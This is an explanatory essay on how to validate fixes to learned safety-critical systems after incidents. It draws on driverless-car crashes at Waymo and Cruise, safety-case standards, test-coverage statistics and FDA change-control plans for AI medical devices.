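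No sensor log existed for these crashes, so an outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, in 91 roles in total. A car that keeps to the speed limit might miss a crash simply by arriving later than the speeding driver did, so the researchers adjusted the timing to ensure the Waymo car would collide unless it acted to avoid it. The other party never reacted. They ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

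| Role that the software took over | Cases | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver whose unexpected move began the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row is not very surprising, because many of those crashes began when a driver ran a red light or drifted out of the lane, which the software is designed not to do. The second row is a harder test. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

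The software is more than five years old, so the results are weak evidence about Waymo's current cars. The study's design is still a useful model, especially its use of an outside firm and the worst-of-five rule. Its main gap is that it used only one reconstruction of each crash, although police records leave real doubt about speeds and positions. Scanlon and colleagues also warned that judging the system by these results alone would risk overfitting its design to a small set of crashes.

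### Objections and replies

Overfitting is a bigger worry for a targeted fix, because the engineers have studied the incident and can keep changing the software until it passes. If they retrain a network on the incident itself, it may learn that one scene and little else. A car that has memorised the scene still wouldn't crash in it, so the claim about the incident holds, but memorising undermines any wider conclusion. A careful maker would therefore keep some variants of the incident from the engineers until the final test, or have an outsider choose them.

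Simulating how people behave is harder. The simplest method, log replay, has everyone else repeat their recorded movements. If the fixed car brakes earlier than the original did, the driver behind it won't react and may hit it. Li and colleagues measured this effect in 656 paired episodes. With log replay, 195 ended in a collision that was not the tested car's fault, nearly all of them rear-end collisions. When the other vehicles could react, the number fell to 9. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, but that increase could be due to chance.

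Some researchers still prefer log replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive road users in training but not in testing, because test results would otherwise depend partly on the accuracy of the simulated traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays recorded movements in 800 scenarios to preserve what people did. Scanlon and colleagues defended their unresponsive drivers as a cautious choice, since real drivers often brake or swerve before a crash.

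That defence works when a reaction would have helped, but people can also react badly. The man with the trolley might see the shuttle slow down, step forward, and then freeze. Learned models of other drivers are improving, and *nuPlan-R* (2025) finds them more realistic than older rule-based ones. Li and colleagues say, however, that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. They used recorded behaviour to fit their model of when pedestrians step into the road, but the recordings had too few examples of pedestrians responding to a car that gives way, so they set that effect by assumption. The simulated results of a fix that makes a car give way more often would depend heavily on that assumption.

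How much other people's reactions matter varies from fix to fix. In Cruise's October crash, the pedestrian was under the car and could not have changed the result. Whether a fix for merging into dense traffic worked would depend on how other people reacted at every moment.

The last objection is that passing in one situation is weak evidence that the system will pass in similar ones. A learned controller is nonlinear, so it can handle the recorded trolley and miss a pram in the same place. Varying the incident partly answers this objection. Testing every combination of ten values for three quantities takes 1,000 runs, which is easy, but for ten quantities it takes ten billion. Engineers therefore have to choose what to vary, and they base that choice on their own understanding of the crash. A grid of speeds and distances would not have included the steam that made the retrained shuttle brake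 in front of a bus.

### What a passed replay supports

A replay is probably the best evidence available for the incident claim. It is strong evidence when the old software crashes in the same reconstruction, the new software passes many runs with some margin, and the result doesn't depend on guesses about how people would react. Cruise's October claim could probably have met that standard, but the company's report includes no results that outsiders can check.

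Simulation supports the class claim only for the variants tested. To support "would not recur", Cruise would have needed to simulate buses at many angles, distances and speeds, and to have some reason to think that these covered the ways a bus can block the view of its own front half. Similarly, a regression suite supports the no-regression claim only for the situations in its library.

A replay provides almost no evidence for the overall claim that the system is safe. When Cruise fixed its bus problem in March 2023, the collision-detection flaw had been in its driverless software since October 2021. The bus fix may have worked exactly as Cruise said, but replaying the bus crash would not have shown what the same cars might do with a pedestrian underneath them.

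## Second view: argue that the whole class of situations is covered

People who hold the second view think any maker that treats each incident as a separate bug should expect a crash like Cruise's in October.

Before release, a careful maker writes a safety case, which is an argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Narrower claims, such as "the shuttle detects people in the road early enough to stop", support that conclusion, and evidence supports those claims. If the safety case ruled out an incident that then happens, one of the claims was false or a necessary claim was missing. The maker can change the software without learning which. On this view, the maker has to repair the argument as well as the behaviour, and then show that the corrected claim holds for the whole class of situations it describes.

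Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, is a prominent advocate of this view. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem* he calls the repeated incidents "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument". Waymo's validation had missed a problem that engineers had already tried to fix, so he sees no reason to take the company's word for the next fix. He also says that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos, because in many of them the car never visibly stopped or slowed. If he is right, Waymo drew the class too narrowly, fixing cars that stopped and then set off too early but not cars that never stopped. Koopman had videos and public statements but not Waymo's logs, so the mismatch is a reason to ask for the logs but doesn't prove that he is right.

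He counts the pass on the morning of 12 January as one more failure, although a remote assistant had wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. It is unfair to count this against the hotfix but reasonable to count it against the safety case. Waymo relies on its assistants to settle what the car is unsure about, so the safety case needs a claim that they answer correctly, and this error counts against that claim.

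### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 is a US safety standard for autonomous products, and Koopman was a principal contributor to it. The third and current edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard requires a safety case and a set of "safety performance indicators" to test it against events. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If a claim allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident may be the one allowed. A run of them across the fleet means the claim is false, and Koopman and Kane write that the safety argument should then be updated.

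According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), when an indicator crosses its threshold under the standard, the maker should look for the root cause and then update the safety case, the way it operates the fleet, and the system itself. Operational changes range from lower speeds to grounding every vehicle. The maker must also consider whether a software update calls for new indicators, and it must record which version of the system produced each measurement. Without that record, good results from the old software could be counted as evidence for the fixed version.

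Ratiu and colleagues explain that a claim is false if any of its indicators crosses a threshold, but that it can also be false when none has. If a loss occurs without any lower-level indicator crossing its threshold first, they suggest treating it as evidence that the maker chose its indicators badly. The shuttle's collision would be such a loss if nobody had been tracking how late the shuttle detected people.

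ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an international standard that deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It divides their causes into insufficient specification and insufficient performance. If nobody specified what the shuttle should do about people pushing things, the specification was insufficient. If somebody did, and the network still scored the man at 0.46, the problem was insufficient performance. Retraining may fix the performance problem, but it won't reveal what else the specification lacks.

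ISO 21448 also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Testing is supposed to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. An incident moves one situation from unknown to known, and a class argument is meant to do the same for similar situations. The 2022 edition is still the published one, although ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI components in road vehicles.

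UL 4600 and ISO 21448 do not give a step-by-step method for a single neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. Its method, from the University of York, has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. The team must repeat the deployment stage for every update, and problems found at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so it would not address the error of the assistant who misjudged the school bus.

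### Working through one fix

Suppose the safety case for the shuttle that hit the man with the luggage trolley included the claim that the perception network detects anyone on the road from at least 25 metres away, in any light in which the shuttle runs. The collision showed that this was false. The engineers also need to ask why the test recordings used as evidence for this claim didn't expose the problem. If hardly any of them showed a person pushing something, the claim that the recordings represented the people the shuttle would meet was also false.

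Next the engineers decide what the man with the trolley is an example of. This is hard because a network may group things differently from a person. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a perception system, tested by Koopman's team, that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. An engineer who had only seen it miss road workers might have defined the class as road workers and never tested the system on a child in a yellow raincoat.

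One precaution is to change one feature of the failed scene at a time. Suppose the score rises only from 0.46 to 0.48 when the engineers remove the trolley, but rises to 0.80 when they give the man a lighter jacket instead. Then the class is probably people in dark clothing at dusk, and 4,000 new recordings of trolleys would be mostly wasted.

The engineers then describe the class by parameters: light level, contrast between clothing and background, the size of anything the person is pushing, walking speed, direction, and the shuttle's own speed. The range of each parameter should come from the operating domain rather than from what the test team finds convenient to film.

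After that they choose which cases to test. If they sample cases as often as they occur in service, they will spend nearly all their time on easy ones. Importance sampling avoids this by picking hard cases more often and then correcting for it:

weight of a result = how often the case occurs in service ÷ how often the test picks it

If very dark clothing at dusk makes up one encounter in 1,000 but half of the tests, each failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used an adaptive version of this method to look for rare failures of a whole driving system, including its learned perception, in simulation. The correction depends on knowing how often hard cases occur. If very dark clothing is ten times as common as the engineers think, their estimate of failures from it will be a tenth of the true figure.

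Developers should set acceptance criteria before they see any results. The shuttle's maker might require late braking in fewer than one encounter in 5,000 across the class, and in fewer than one in 500 for every combination of light and clothing. Without the second condition, a network could pass even if it braked late for nearly everyone who wears black. Showing with 95% confidence that the network meets the first condition would take about 15,000 randomly chosen encounters without a failure. The criteria also need to be in units that relate to road conditions. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof that a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little evidence of how it performs in rain.

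Passing those tests isn't enough, because random samples can miss small pockets of failure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts stopping distance and works at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rain except three. They would gather more data around those three points to find where the unsafe conditions begin and end. They also want the people who verify a network to be independent of those who built it, and the builders to have no access to the verification data.

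Koopman and his co-authors call a related trap the pesticide paradox. Fixing bugs until a test suite passes removes only the bugs that the suite can find. The shuttle can also pass a test by luck. It might avoid the man because its planner happened to choose a path around him, even though the network never detected him, so the engineers should check why each test passed.

Finally, the engineers write down what they still don't know. The new argument may assume that the street lights work and that nobody crosses faster than a jogging pace. The shuttle can monitor some of these assumptions and slow down or stop when one fails. The engineers would also track an indicator for the repaired claim, perhaps the share of pedestrians the shuttle first detects from less than 25 metres away. This could reveal a bad fix before another collision happens.

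Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, go further and use such measurements to revise the risk assessment behind a safety case, with a self-taxiing aircraft as their example. It is less clear how quickly good results should restore confidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that when a safety argument has no numbers, experts can take sustained good performance into account only through periodic reviews, whereas in a numerical argument its effect can be modelled directly.

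### How much did the tests cover?

Saying that tests "cover" a class of situations requires a way to measure coverage. For ordinary code, engineers measure how much of the program the tests have run. The strictest measure in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation rules expect for the most critical flight software. It requires tests showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

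Imagine a rule that brakes if the laser scanner *or* the camera detects an obstacle, *and* the car is moving. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Laser detects | Camera detects | Car moving | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the laser and give different results, so the laser matters. In the same way, tests 2 and 3 show that the camera matters, and tests 1 and 4 show that the car's motion matters. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the two sensors, test 1 would fail.

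This works because a programmer wrote the decisions into the code. A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with hardly any branches, so a single photograph of an empty street can exercise nearly all of the code. The network's behaviour comes from the values of its weights, which MC/DC doesn't cover.

Researchers therefore tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above some level. Low coverage seemed to mean that parts of the network had stayed inactive throughout testing. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test inputs that deliberately raised coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards particular answers, so a maker who aimed for high coverage would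 have ended up with a worse test suite. AMLAS, published a few months later, still lists two neuron-coverage tools as examples of evidence, though it warns that the analogy with code coverage is loose.

The alternative is to count situations. Hawkins and colleagues take this approach when they require evidence to cover the relevant "dimensions of variability" and their combinations. Testing every combination of ten quantities with ten values each is impractical, but there are only 4,500 pairs of values, and about 120 well-chosen runs can include every pair, such as a dark jacket on a wet road. Those runs may well miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is also low.

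Situation coverage is also limited by the list of parameters it uses. Koopman and his co-authors imagine a network that has learned, from a chance pattern in its training data, to use shirt colour to predict whether a person will step into the road. A test plan that left out shirt colour could reach 100% coverage without detecting the problem.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking gives a rough idea of how much a list leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate is

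chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters

The last encounter in a record was of a new type if that type appears nowhere else in the record. If the order of encounters doesn't matter, each was equally likely to come last. So the chance that the last one was new is about the share of encounters whose type appears only once, and the chance that the next one will be new should be about the same.

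Suppose the shuttle's maker sorts 10,000 encounters with pedestrians into types and finds 40 types that occurred only once. The estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so about 40 of the next 10,000 encounters should be of types absent from the first 10,000. If another 20 types had occurred exactly twice, the standard error would be about 0.09 percentage points, giving a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

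The estimate assumes that future encounters will come from the same mixture as past ones. A shuttle that moves to a new town, or starts running in winter, needs a new count. The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent, which they often aren't. If the seven Waymo cars of 18 May all met the same freeway closure, the count would record one unusual situation seven times. That situation would then not be among the types seen once, and the estimate would be too low. Counting each closure only once would help avoid this.

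The estimate also depends on how the maker divides encounters into types. If every person on foot is "a pedestrian", there are no rare types and the estimate is zero. With much finer types, nearly every encounter is unique. Two encounters should count as different types when the difference between them changes the system's behaviour, but the engineers know only some of those differences. A new type of encounter also needn't be dangerous, and the shuttle may handle nearly all of the 0.4% well.

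### The heavy tail

Koopman also raises the main objection to fixing problems class by class. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) imagines a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles and compares two explanations for that rate. In both, the maker tests for a billion miles and fixes every type of surprise the car meets.

In the first case there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The test fleet meets each type about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second case there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 *billion* miles. The fleet still meets about 1,000 surprises, but these cover only 1% of the types. After roughly a thousand successful fixes, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

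The heavy tail undermines the step from many true class claims to the overall claim that the system is safe. The class claims themselves could still hold, because every one of those fixes could come with a flawless class argument. Even small side effects could also cancel the benefit, since the thousand fixes would achieve nothing if each created just one new surprise as rare as the one it removed.

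The Good-Turing estimate can help a maker tell which case it is closer to. In Koopman's first case, hardly any of the 1,000 surprises would be of a type seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new type would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 would be of a type seen only once, so the estimate would be 99%. Real surprises surely vary in frequency and harm, and fleets tend to meet the common ones first, so the real situation is probably somewhere between the two cases. Driverless-car companies could calculate the figure from their own logs, and publishing it would do more to settle the argument than publishing another total of miles driven.

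The usual reply is that learned systems can generalise. Tech Brew (2026) quotes one commentator, Carlson, who argues that end-to-end models make a vehicle more flexible and let it work through scenarios it has never seen. If so, Koopman's arithmetic is too pessimistic, because he assumes that each fix removes a single type. If each fix also removed 50 related types that nobody had met yet, with no overlap between fixes, the same thousand fixes would eliminate about half of the 100,000 types and double the distance between surprises to roughly 2 million miles.

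There is little evidence on how far fixes spread. *Diagnosing the long tail*, by Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, says that simply adding data and computing power brings diminishing returns on rare cases. Mobileye had a reason to say this because it was introducing its own targeted tools at the time, but it would also profit from a car that generalised without them.

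Koopman doubts that retraining reliably fixes even the case it targets. His example is Waymo's trouble with school buses, which continued after the company collected extra data on them in Austin. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, because it can be hard to work out what data would remove an unwanted behavior, though he says the question is still open. Waymo doesn't fit that theory well, since it keeps a separate layer that checks the car's proposed paths. The failures may have had more to do with how Waymo diagnosed the problem, or with its remote assistants.

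A maker could test directly whether a fix extends to other cases. Before retraining the shuttle on people with trolleys, the maker could set aside recordings of prams, wheelchairs and people carrying ladders, then test the old and new networks on these as well as on trolleys. If late braking fell only for trolleys, the fix would cover only that type, and Koopman's arithmetic would probably apply.

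Koopman asks whether makers can catch enough rare cases for the public to accept the remaining risk, but he doesn't expect them to catch every one. He thinks driverless taxis are at least a decade from handling enough of these cases without human help, if they ever do. Until then, he would rely on remote assistants for new situations and keep the cars out of situations known to cause problems. For example, he suggested that Waymo avoid school buses during loading hours, using the stop locations and times that districts already publish.

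Such restrictions can fail too. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman writes that Waymo's cars kept driving after quick fixes for flooded roads, school buses and freeway construction, and had further incidents with each. The freeway fix included operational measures roughly like those he recommends, but cars still drove into construction. A company can only keep its cars away from closures it knows about, so it also has to argue that the restriction covers the whole class of situations.

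Most of these failures can't be excused as part of the heavy tail. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, which is enough to define the class, sample it and measure how often the cars make mistakes.

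## Third view: agree the change plan in advance and monitor the result

California has told Waymo to show that its cars will reliably notice freeway work zones, apparently without specifying a failure rate. Under the third view, the regulator and the company would have agreed on a rate, and on how to measure it, before anything went wrong. The company could then change the system within those limits and monitor the result.

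The view is most developed in US medical-device regulation, where supporters base their case on how often devices that use learned models change. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article in favour of the approach, argues that a one-off approval assumes a device will stay the same, while learned models evolve as they meet new data. That is a little overstated, since a network changes only when a person or a program retrains it, but makers do want to retrain often. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients.

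### The default rule

Many medical devices reach the US market through a premarket notification (510(k)), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A maker that later changes the device needs a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in what the device is for.

The word "could" makes this stricter than it sounds. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA says the effect can be good or bad, so a change that makes a device much safer counts too. If the maker's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must submit it even if every routine test goes well. Good test results can only confirm a decision not to submit, and the maker must reconsider that decision if the results are unexpected. On the first view, a passed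 replay and clean regression tests are enough to release a fix, but here they don't exempt it from review.

Calling the change a hot fix, a patch or a tweak makes no difference. A fix made in response to adverse events starts with a presumption against it.

### The FDA's four questions

To decide whether a software change needs a new 510(k), the maker works through these questions in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker usually just documents it.
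2. Does it only return the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, the maker usually documents it too, after analysing its effects.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? Does it add or alter a safeguard that is needed to prevent such harm? A yes to either probably means a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? A yes again probably means a new 510(k).

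Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show how fine a distinction the third question can require. Both involve a surgical robot that has two sets of sensors and halts if they disagree by more than a threshold, and in both the maker wants fewer needless halts. In the first, the maker lets the tip of the instrument travel further after a fault. That change needs a new 510(k), even though the maker's own analysis found the extra distance safe. In the second, the maker calculates the movement better, and the tip stays within the old limit. That change passes the third question. If the FDA regulated driverless shuttles, lowering the braking threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would probably need a submission, because it alters a safeguard against serious harm.

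The maker has to compare each change with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the previous release. Otherwise a long series of small changes could produce a very different device without any one of them triggering a review.

### Returning to a specification that was never complete

The second question matters most after an incident, because it covers the main way to release a repair without a new submission. The FDA applies the same idea to recalls, where a correction that alters the device, rather than just restoring its original specification, may need a new 510(k).

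Another pair of examples shows what "restoring" means. A laboratory analyser stores records of its chemicals in a table. When the table is full, the software should overwrite old records, but it merges them with new ones instead. In the first example, the requirement was sound and a programmer made a coding error, so the maker can correct the code and file the paperwork. In the second, the requirement was badly worded and the code followed it. The maker rewrites the requirement and builds a separate database, and this time the answer to the second question is no. A laboratory would see much the same fault in both cases, but only in the first did the software depart from the maker's existing written requirement.

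This works for ordinary code because the specification exists separately from the program. For a learned function, it is hard to say what the specification is. For example, if an insulin pump stops dosing when a trained network predicts dangerously low blood glucose, "specification" could mean at least three things.

The specification could be a performance figure, such as detecting 90% of lows. A device that missed a single low, even a fatal one, could then still meet the specification, because the figure allows one miss in ten. The maker would have nothing to restore unless detection in use had fallen below 90%. Even then, a retrained network that gets back to 90% may miss lows in different people.

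The specification could instead be the trained network, with every parameter as the FDA cleared it. Restoring the specification would then mean reinstalling that network. This makes sense if a later update caused the incident, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, but it doesn't help if the cleared network already had the flaw.

The specification could also be read as the purpose of the function, such as "stop the insulin in time". Every harmful failure would then breach the specification and every fix would restore compliance, so the exception would cover all such fixes. The FDA's guidance suggests this reading is wrong, because a maker that changes the code after finding a requirement missing, incomplete or ambiguous is supposed to move on to the third question. The FDA's example of an alarm for dangerous heart rhythms also counts against this reading, because enhancing the alarm's detection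 algorithm changes how often it catches those rhythms, and the maker therefore needs a new 510(k).

That leaves a narrow exception for learned functions. A maker can probably use it to correct ordinary code around the network or to go back to the cleared version. A maker that retrains the network after an incident will usually need a new submission, unless the FDA has already agreed to the change.

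### What goes into a change plan

The plan agreed in advance is called a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by exempting changes consistent with an authorised plan from new submissions. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance covers all three main routes to market, including premarket approval, the stricter route required for the riskiest devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, adopted the same three-part structure in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), although some countries may not yet accept such plans.

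The first part, the **description of modifications**, lists the changes the maker plans to make. The FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test. The standard case is retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and signal. A maker might also plan to support new sensor models or improve performance for a particular group of patients. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every device will get the same version.

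The second part, the **modification protocol**, explains how the maker will make and test each change. It has four components:

- *Data.* The maker describes how it will collect new data and keep the test data away from the engineers who train the network. The test data should generally come from different sites.
- *Retraining.* It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the patients' readings.
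- *Performance evaluation.* It sets the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The tests should also cover specifications that the change doesn't target but might affect.
- *Update procedure.* It explains how users will get the new version and learn what has changed, and how the maker will monitor the results.

One of the FDA's invented examples shows how a pass mark works. The maker of a hospital monitor wants to retrain its network to give fewer false alarms. It must show a significant reduction, and the network's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must not fall much below the original's. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test:

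lower confidence limit of (new sensitivity − original sensitivity) > −margin

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the new version scores 1 point lower. If the uncertainty is 0.8 points either way, the true loss is unlikely to exceed 1.8 points, so the version passes. If the uncertainty is 1.5 points, the loss could be 2.5 points, so the version fails. This rule prevents a version from passing merely because its maker had too little test data to detect the harm.

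The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the last modified version. If makers compared each version only with the last one, five updates that each lost 1.5 points could all pass, and the device would end up 7.5 points worse than the one the FDA reviewed.

The plan must also state that if the change fails an evaluation, the maker will record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if a test computer crashed, but a maker in a hurry will be tempted to find such a cause.

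In the third part, the **impact assessment**, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and their combined effect. It resembles a change impact analysis, but the maker writes it before changing anything, so it can cover only the effects the maker expects.

Plans have legal force. A device whose maker departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Even a small departure can require a new submission. In one of the FDA's examples that does, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. Waymo was under no comparable legal obligation when it told the Austin school district that its software updates were in place.

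### An insulin pump after an overdose

The invented case of the insulin pump shows what a plan can do after an accident. The plan's pass marks are modelled on those for the hospital monitor. The pump reads a glucose sensor every five minutes, and its network predicts the wearer's glucose half an hour ahead. The FDA cleared the pump with a plan that lets the maker retrain the network each year on data from new users. Each new version must give fewer false alarms than the original, and its detection rate for low glucose can be at most 2 percentage points lower.

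One evening a man plays football for two hours and then goes to bed. The network misses the fall in his glucose, the pump keeps dosing, and his wife finds him unconscious. The maker discovers that the network misses 30% of lows after hard exercise but only 7% of other lows. It has several possible fixes:

| Fix | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Correct a coding error that delayed the sensor readings | Return to specification, so no new submission |
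| Reinstall the cleared network | Return to specification, but useful only if an update caused the failure |
| Retrain with more recordings of nights after exercise | Inside the plan, if the maker follows the protocol |
| Add heart rate from a watch as a new input | Inside the plan only if the plan describes it |
| Add a rule that stops the insulin whenever glucose falls fast | New submission, because it adds a safeguard against serious harm |

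The last row seems the wrong way round. A rule that stops the insulin has to wait for the FDA although any engineer can read it, while retraining can go ahead and alter the network's behaviour in ways that nobody can read off its parameters. The best defence of this result is that the FDA has already approved the tests for retraining and hasn't seen any for the rule. The rule could also be dangerous, because a pump that stops too often will let glucose climb.

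The third row has a worse problem. Suppose 5% of all lows follow hard exercise. The network then misses about 8% of lows overall. If retraining cuts the miss rate after exercise from 30% to 10%, the overall rate falls to about 7%. If retraining does nothing for people who exercise, the overall rate stays at about 8%, which is still well within the margin. Both versions can pass as long as false alarms fall. The maker could truthfully report that it had met every criterion in an FDA-authorised plan, without any evidence for the class claim that the pump now handles lows after exercise.

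The plan would have caught this if it had included a separate pass mark for lows after exercise. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will evaluate separately, but someone would have had to think of exercise before the accident. Adding the group afterwards changes the plan, and the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission. The maker can run the extra test without one, and a responsible maker would, but outsiders would again have to take its word for the result.

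The same plan supports the no-regression claim better, because the maker has to compare the new version with the old ones against criteria it chose before it had a fix to defend. But the comparison, like a regression suite, covers only what somebody thought to include. The plan might have no pass mark for children, for example.

### How makers use plans so far

Most AI medical devices don't have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the public summaries of 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, four were in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. Radiology software typically analyses images for a doctor, who can disagree with it, so experience with these plans is a weak guide to how they would work for pumps and other devices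 that act on their own output.

Fibresolve, an AI device that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, is a real example of a device updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the procedure. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and overall specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to check that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients. Only this last check could have exposed the pump's problem, and only if it covered the right subgroups. But the Fibresolve update was a planned improvement, the use that plans suit best, rather than a repair after an accident.

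Outsiders often can't check how a device performs for subgroups of patients. In the review of 168 devices, only 73 of the public summaries reported the sex of the patients in the data, and 26 reported their race or ethnicity. The FDA may require labelling that helps people use a device safely as it changes, but makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A doctor may therefore know that a pump has a change plan without knowing what the pump had to achieve to pass.

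A count of plans also can't show whether devices updated under them are safer than others. That would take records of harm for each version. The FDA does ask makers how they will track adverse events for different updates. If makers tracked them consistently and published the results, the comparison would be possible. The FDA is still considering how to do monitoring. Its August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI asked for comments on how to monitor them after release, among other topics (FDA, 2026).

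### Can a plan anticipate an accident?

The obvious objection is that accidents, unlike improvements, aren't planned. An incident often shows that the maker misunderstood its own device, and the same misunderstanding probably shaped the plan. The pump's maker left exercise out of its pass marks for the same reason that its training data had too few nights after exercise. Letting the maker repair the pump under that plan means relying on its judgement just after an accident has given people a reason to doubt that judgement.

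The FDA answers this in part by making plans optional. A maker with a plan can still send a particular fix for review, and the FDA doesn't treat that as a departure from the plan. Review will often be the right choice after a serious incident, but a maker that can choose either route has an obvious incentive to use the plan because it is faster.

A plan can prepare for harm without predicting its cause. The FDA asks makers how they will respond to previously unknown risks or newly recognised high-risk groups, and whether they have criteria for rolling an update back. The pump's maker could commit to rolling back any update if severe lows rose above a set number per 10,000 nights of use, without having to foresee that football might cause them. If the original network had the same flaw, rolling back wouldn't help, so the plan would need a further step, such as switching off automatic dosing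 overnight until the maker had a fix. The plan only works if the monitoring is sensitive enough to detect the rise.

Makers could also ask for broader plans. A plan that allowed "any retraining that reduces missed lows" would cover almost every repair to the pump's network, but it would give the regulator very little to assess. The FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a wider set of changes, but IMDRF warns that plans already make submissions harder to prepare and review, and suggests keeping the number of changes small. So the plans that are easiest for regulators to assess are the least likely to cover the repair needed after the next accident.

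### Using the same test data again

The other main objection is that a maker learns something about the test each time it reuses the test data. Good test data are expensive, especially for rare emergencies, so a maker that updates its system every year will want to reuse them.

Suppose the pump's test set contains 400 lows and the original network detects 90% of lows in the long run. Chance alone will move a score on this test by about 1.5 points in either direction. Now suppose the maker trains 20 new networks, none of them really better than the original, and picks the one with the highest score. If their errors were unrelated, the winner would score about 93%, and the maker would report an improvement of 3 points that doesn't exist. If each network had a 5% chance of passing a test for improvement by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is

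1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Networks trained on similar data tend to miss the same lows, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of attempts, so each network must pass at the 0.25% level. To keep the same chance of recognising a real improvement, say 80%, the maker would need about twice as many lows in the test set. This correction works only if the maker chooses the 20 networks before it sees any results. If the engineers look at which lows the third network missed and design the fourth around them, they are training on the test set by hand, and the number of attempts no longer measures how much they have learned from it.

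The FDA knows about the problem. In non-binding guidance, it asks makers who plan to reuse test data to consider how they will stop developers from learning too much about the data and the results, but this doesn't limit reuse. The FDA's research programme on evolving AI devices also lists a 2022 paper by Feng, Pennello and colleagues on reusing test data. Some of them have worked on the subject for the agency. A maker can reduce the problem by having an outside body hold the test set and report only a pass or a fail, or by adding fresh cases for every update.

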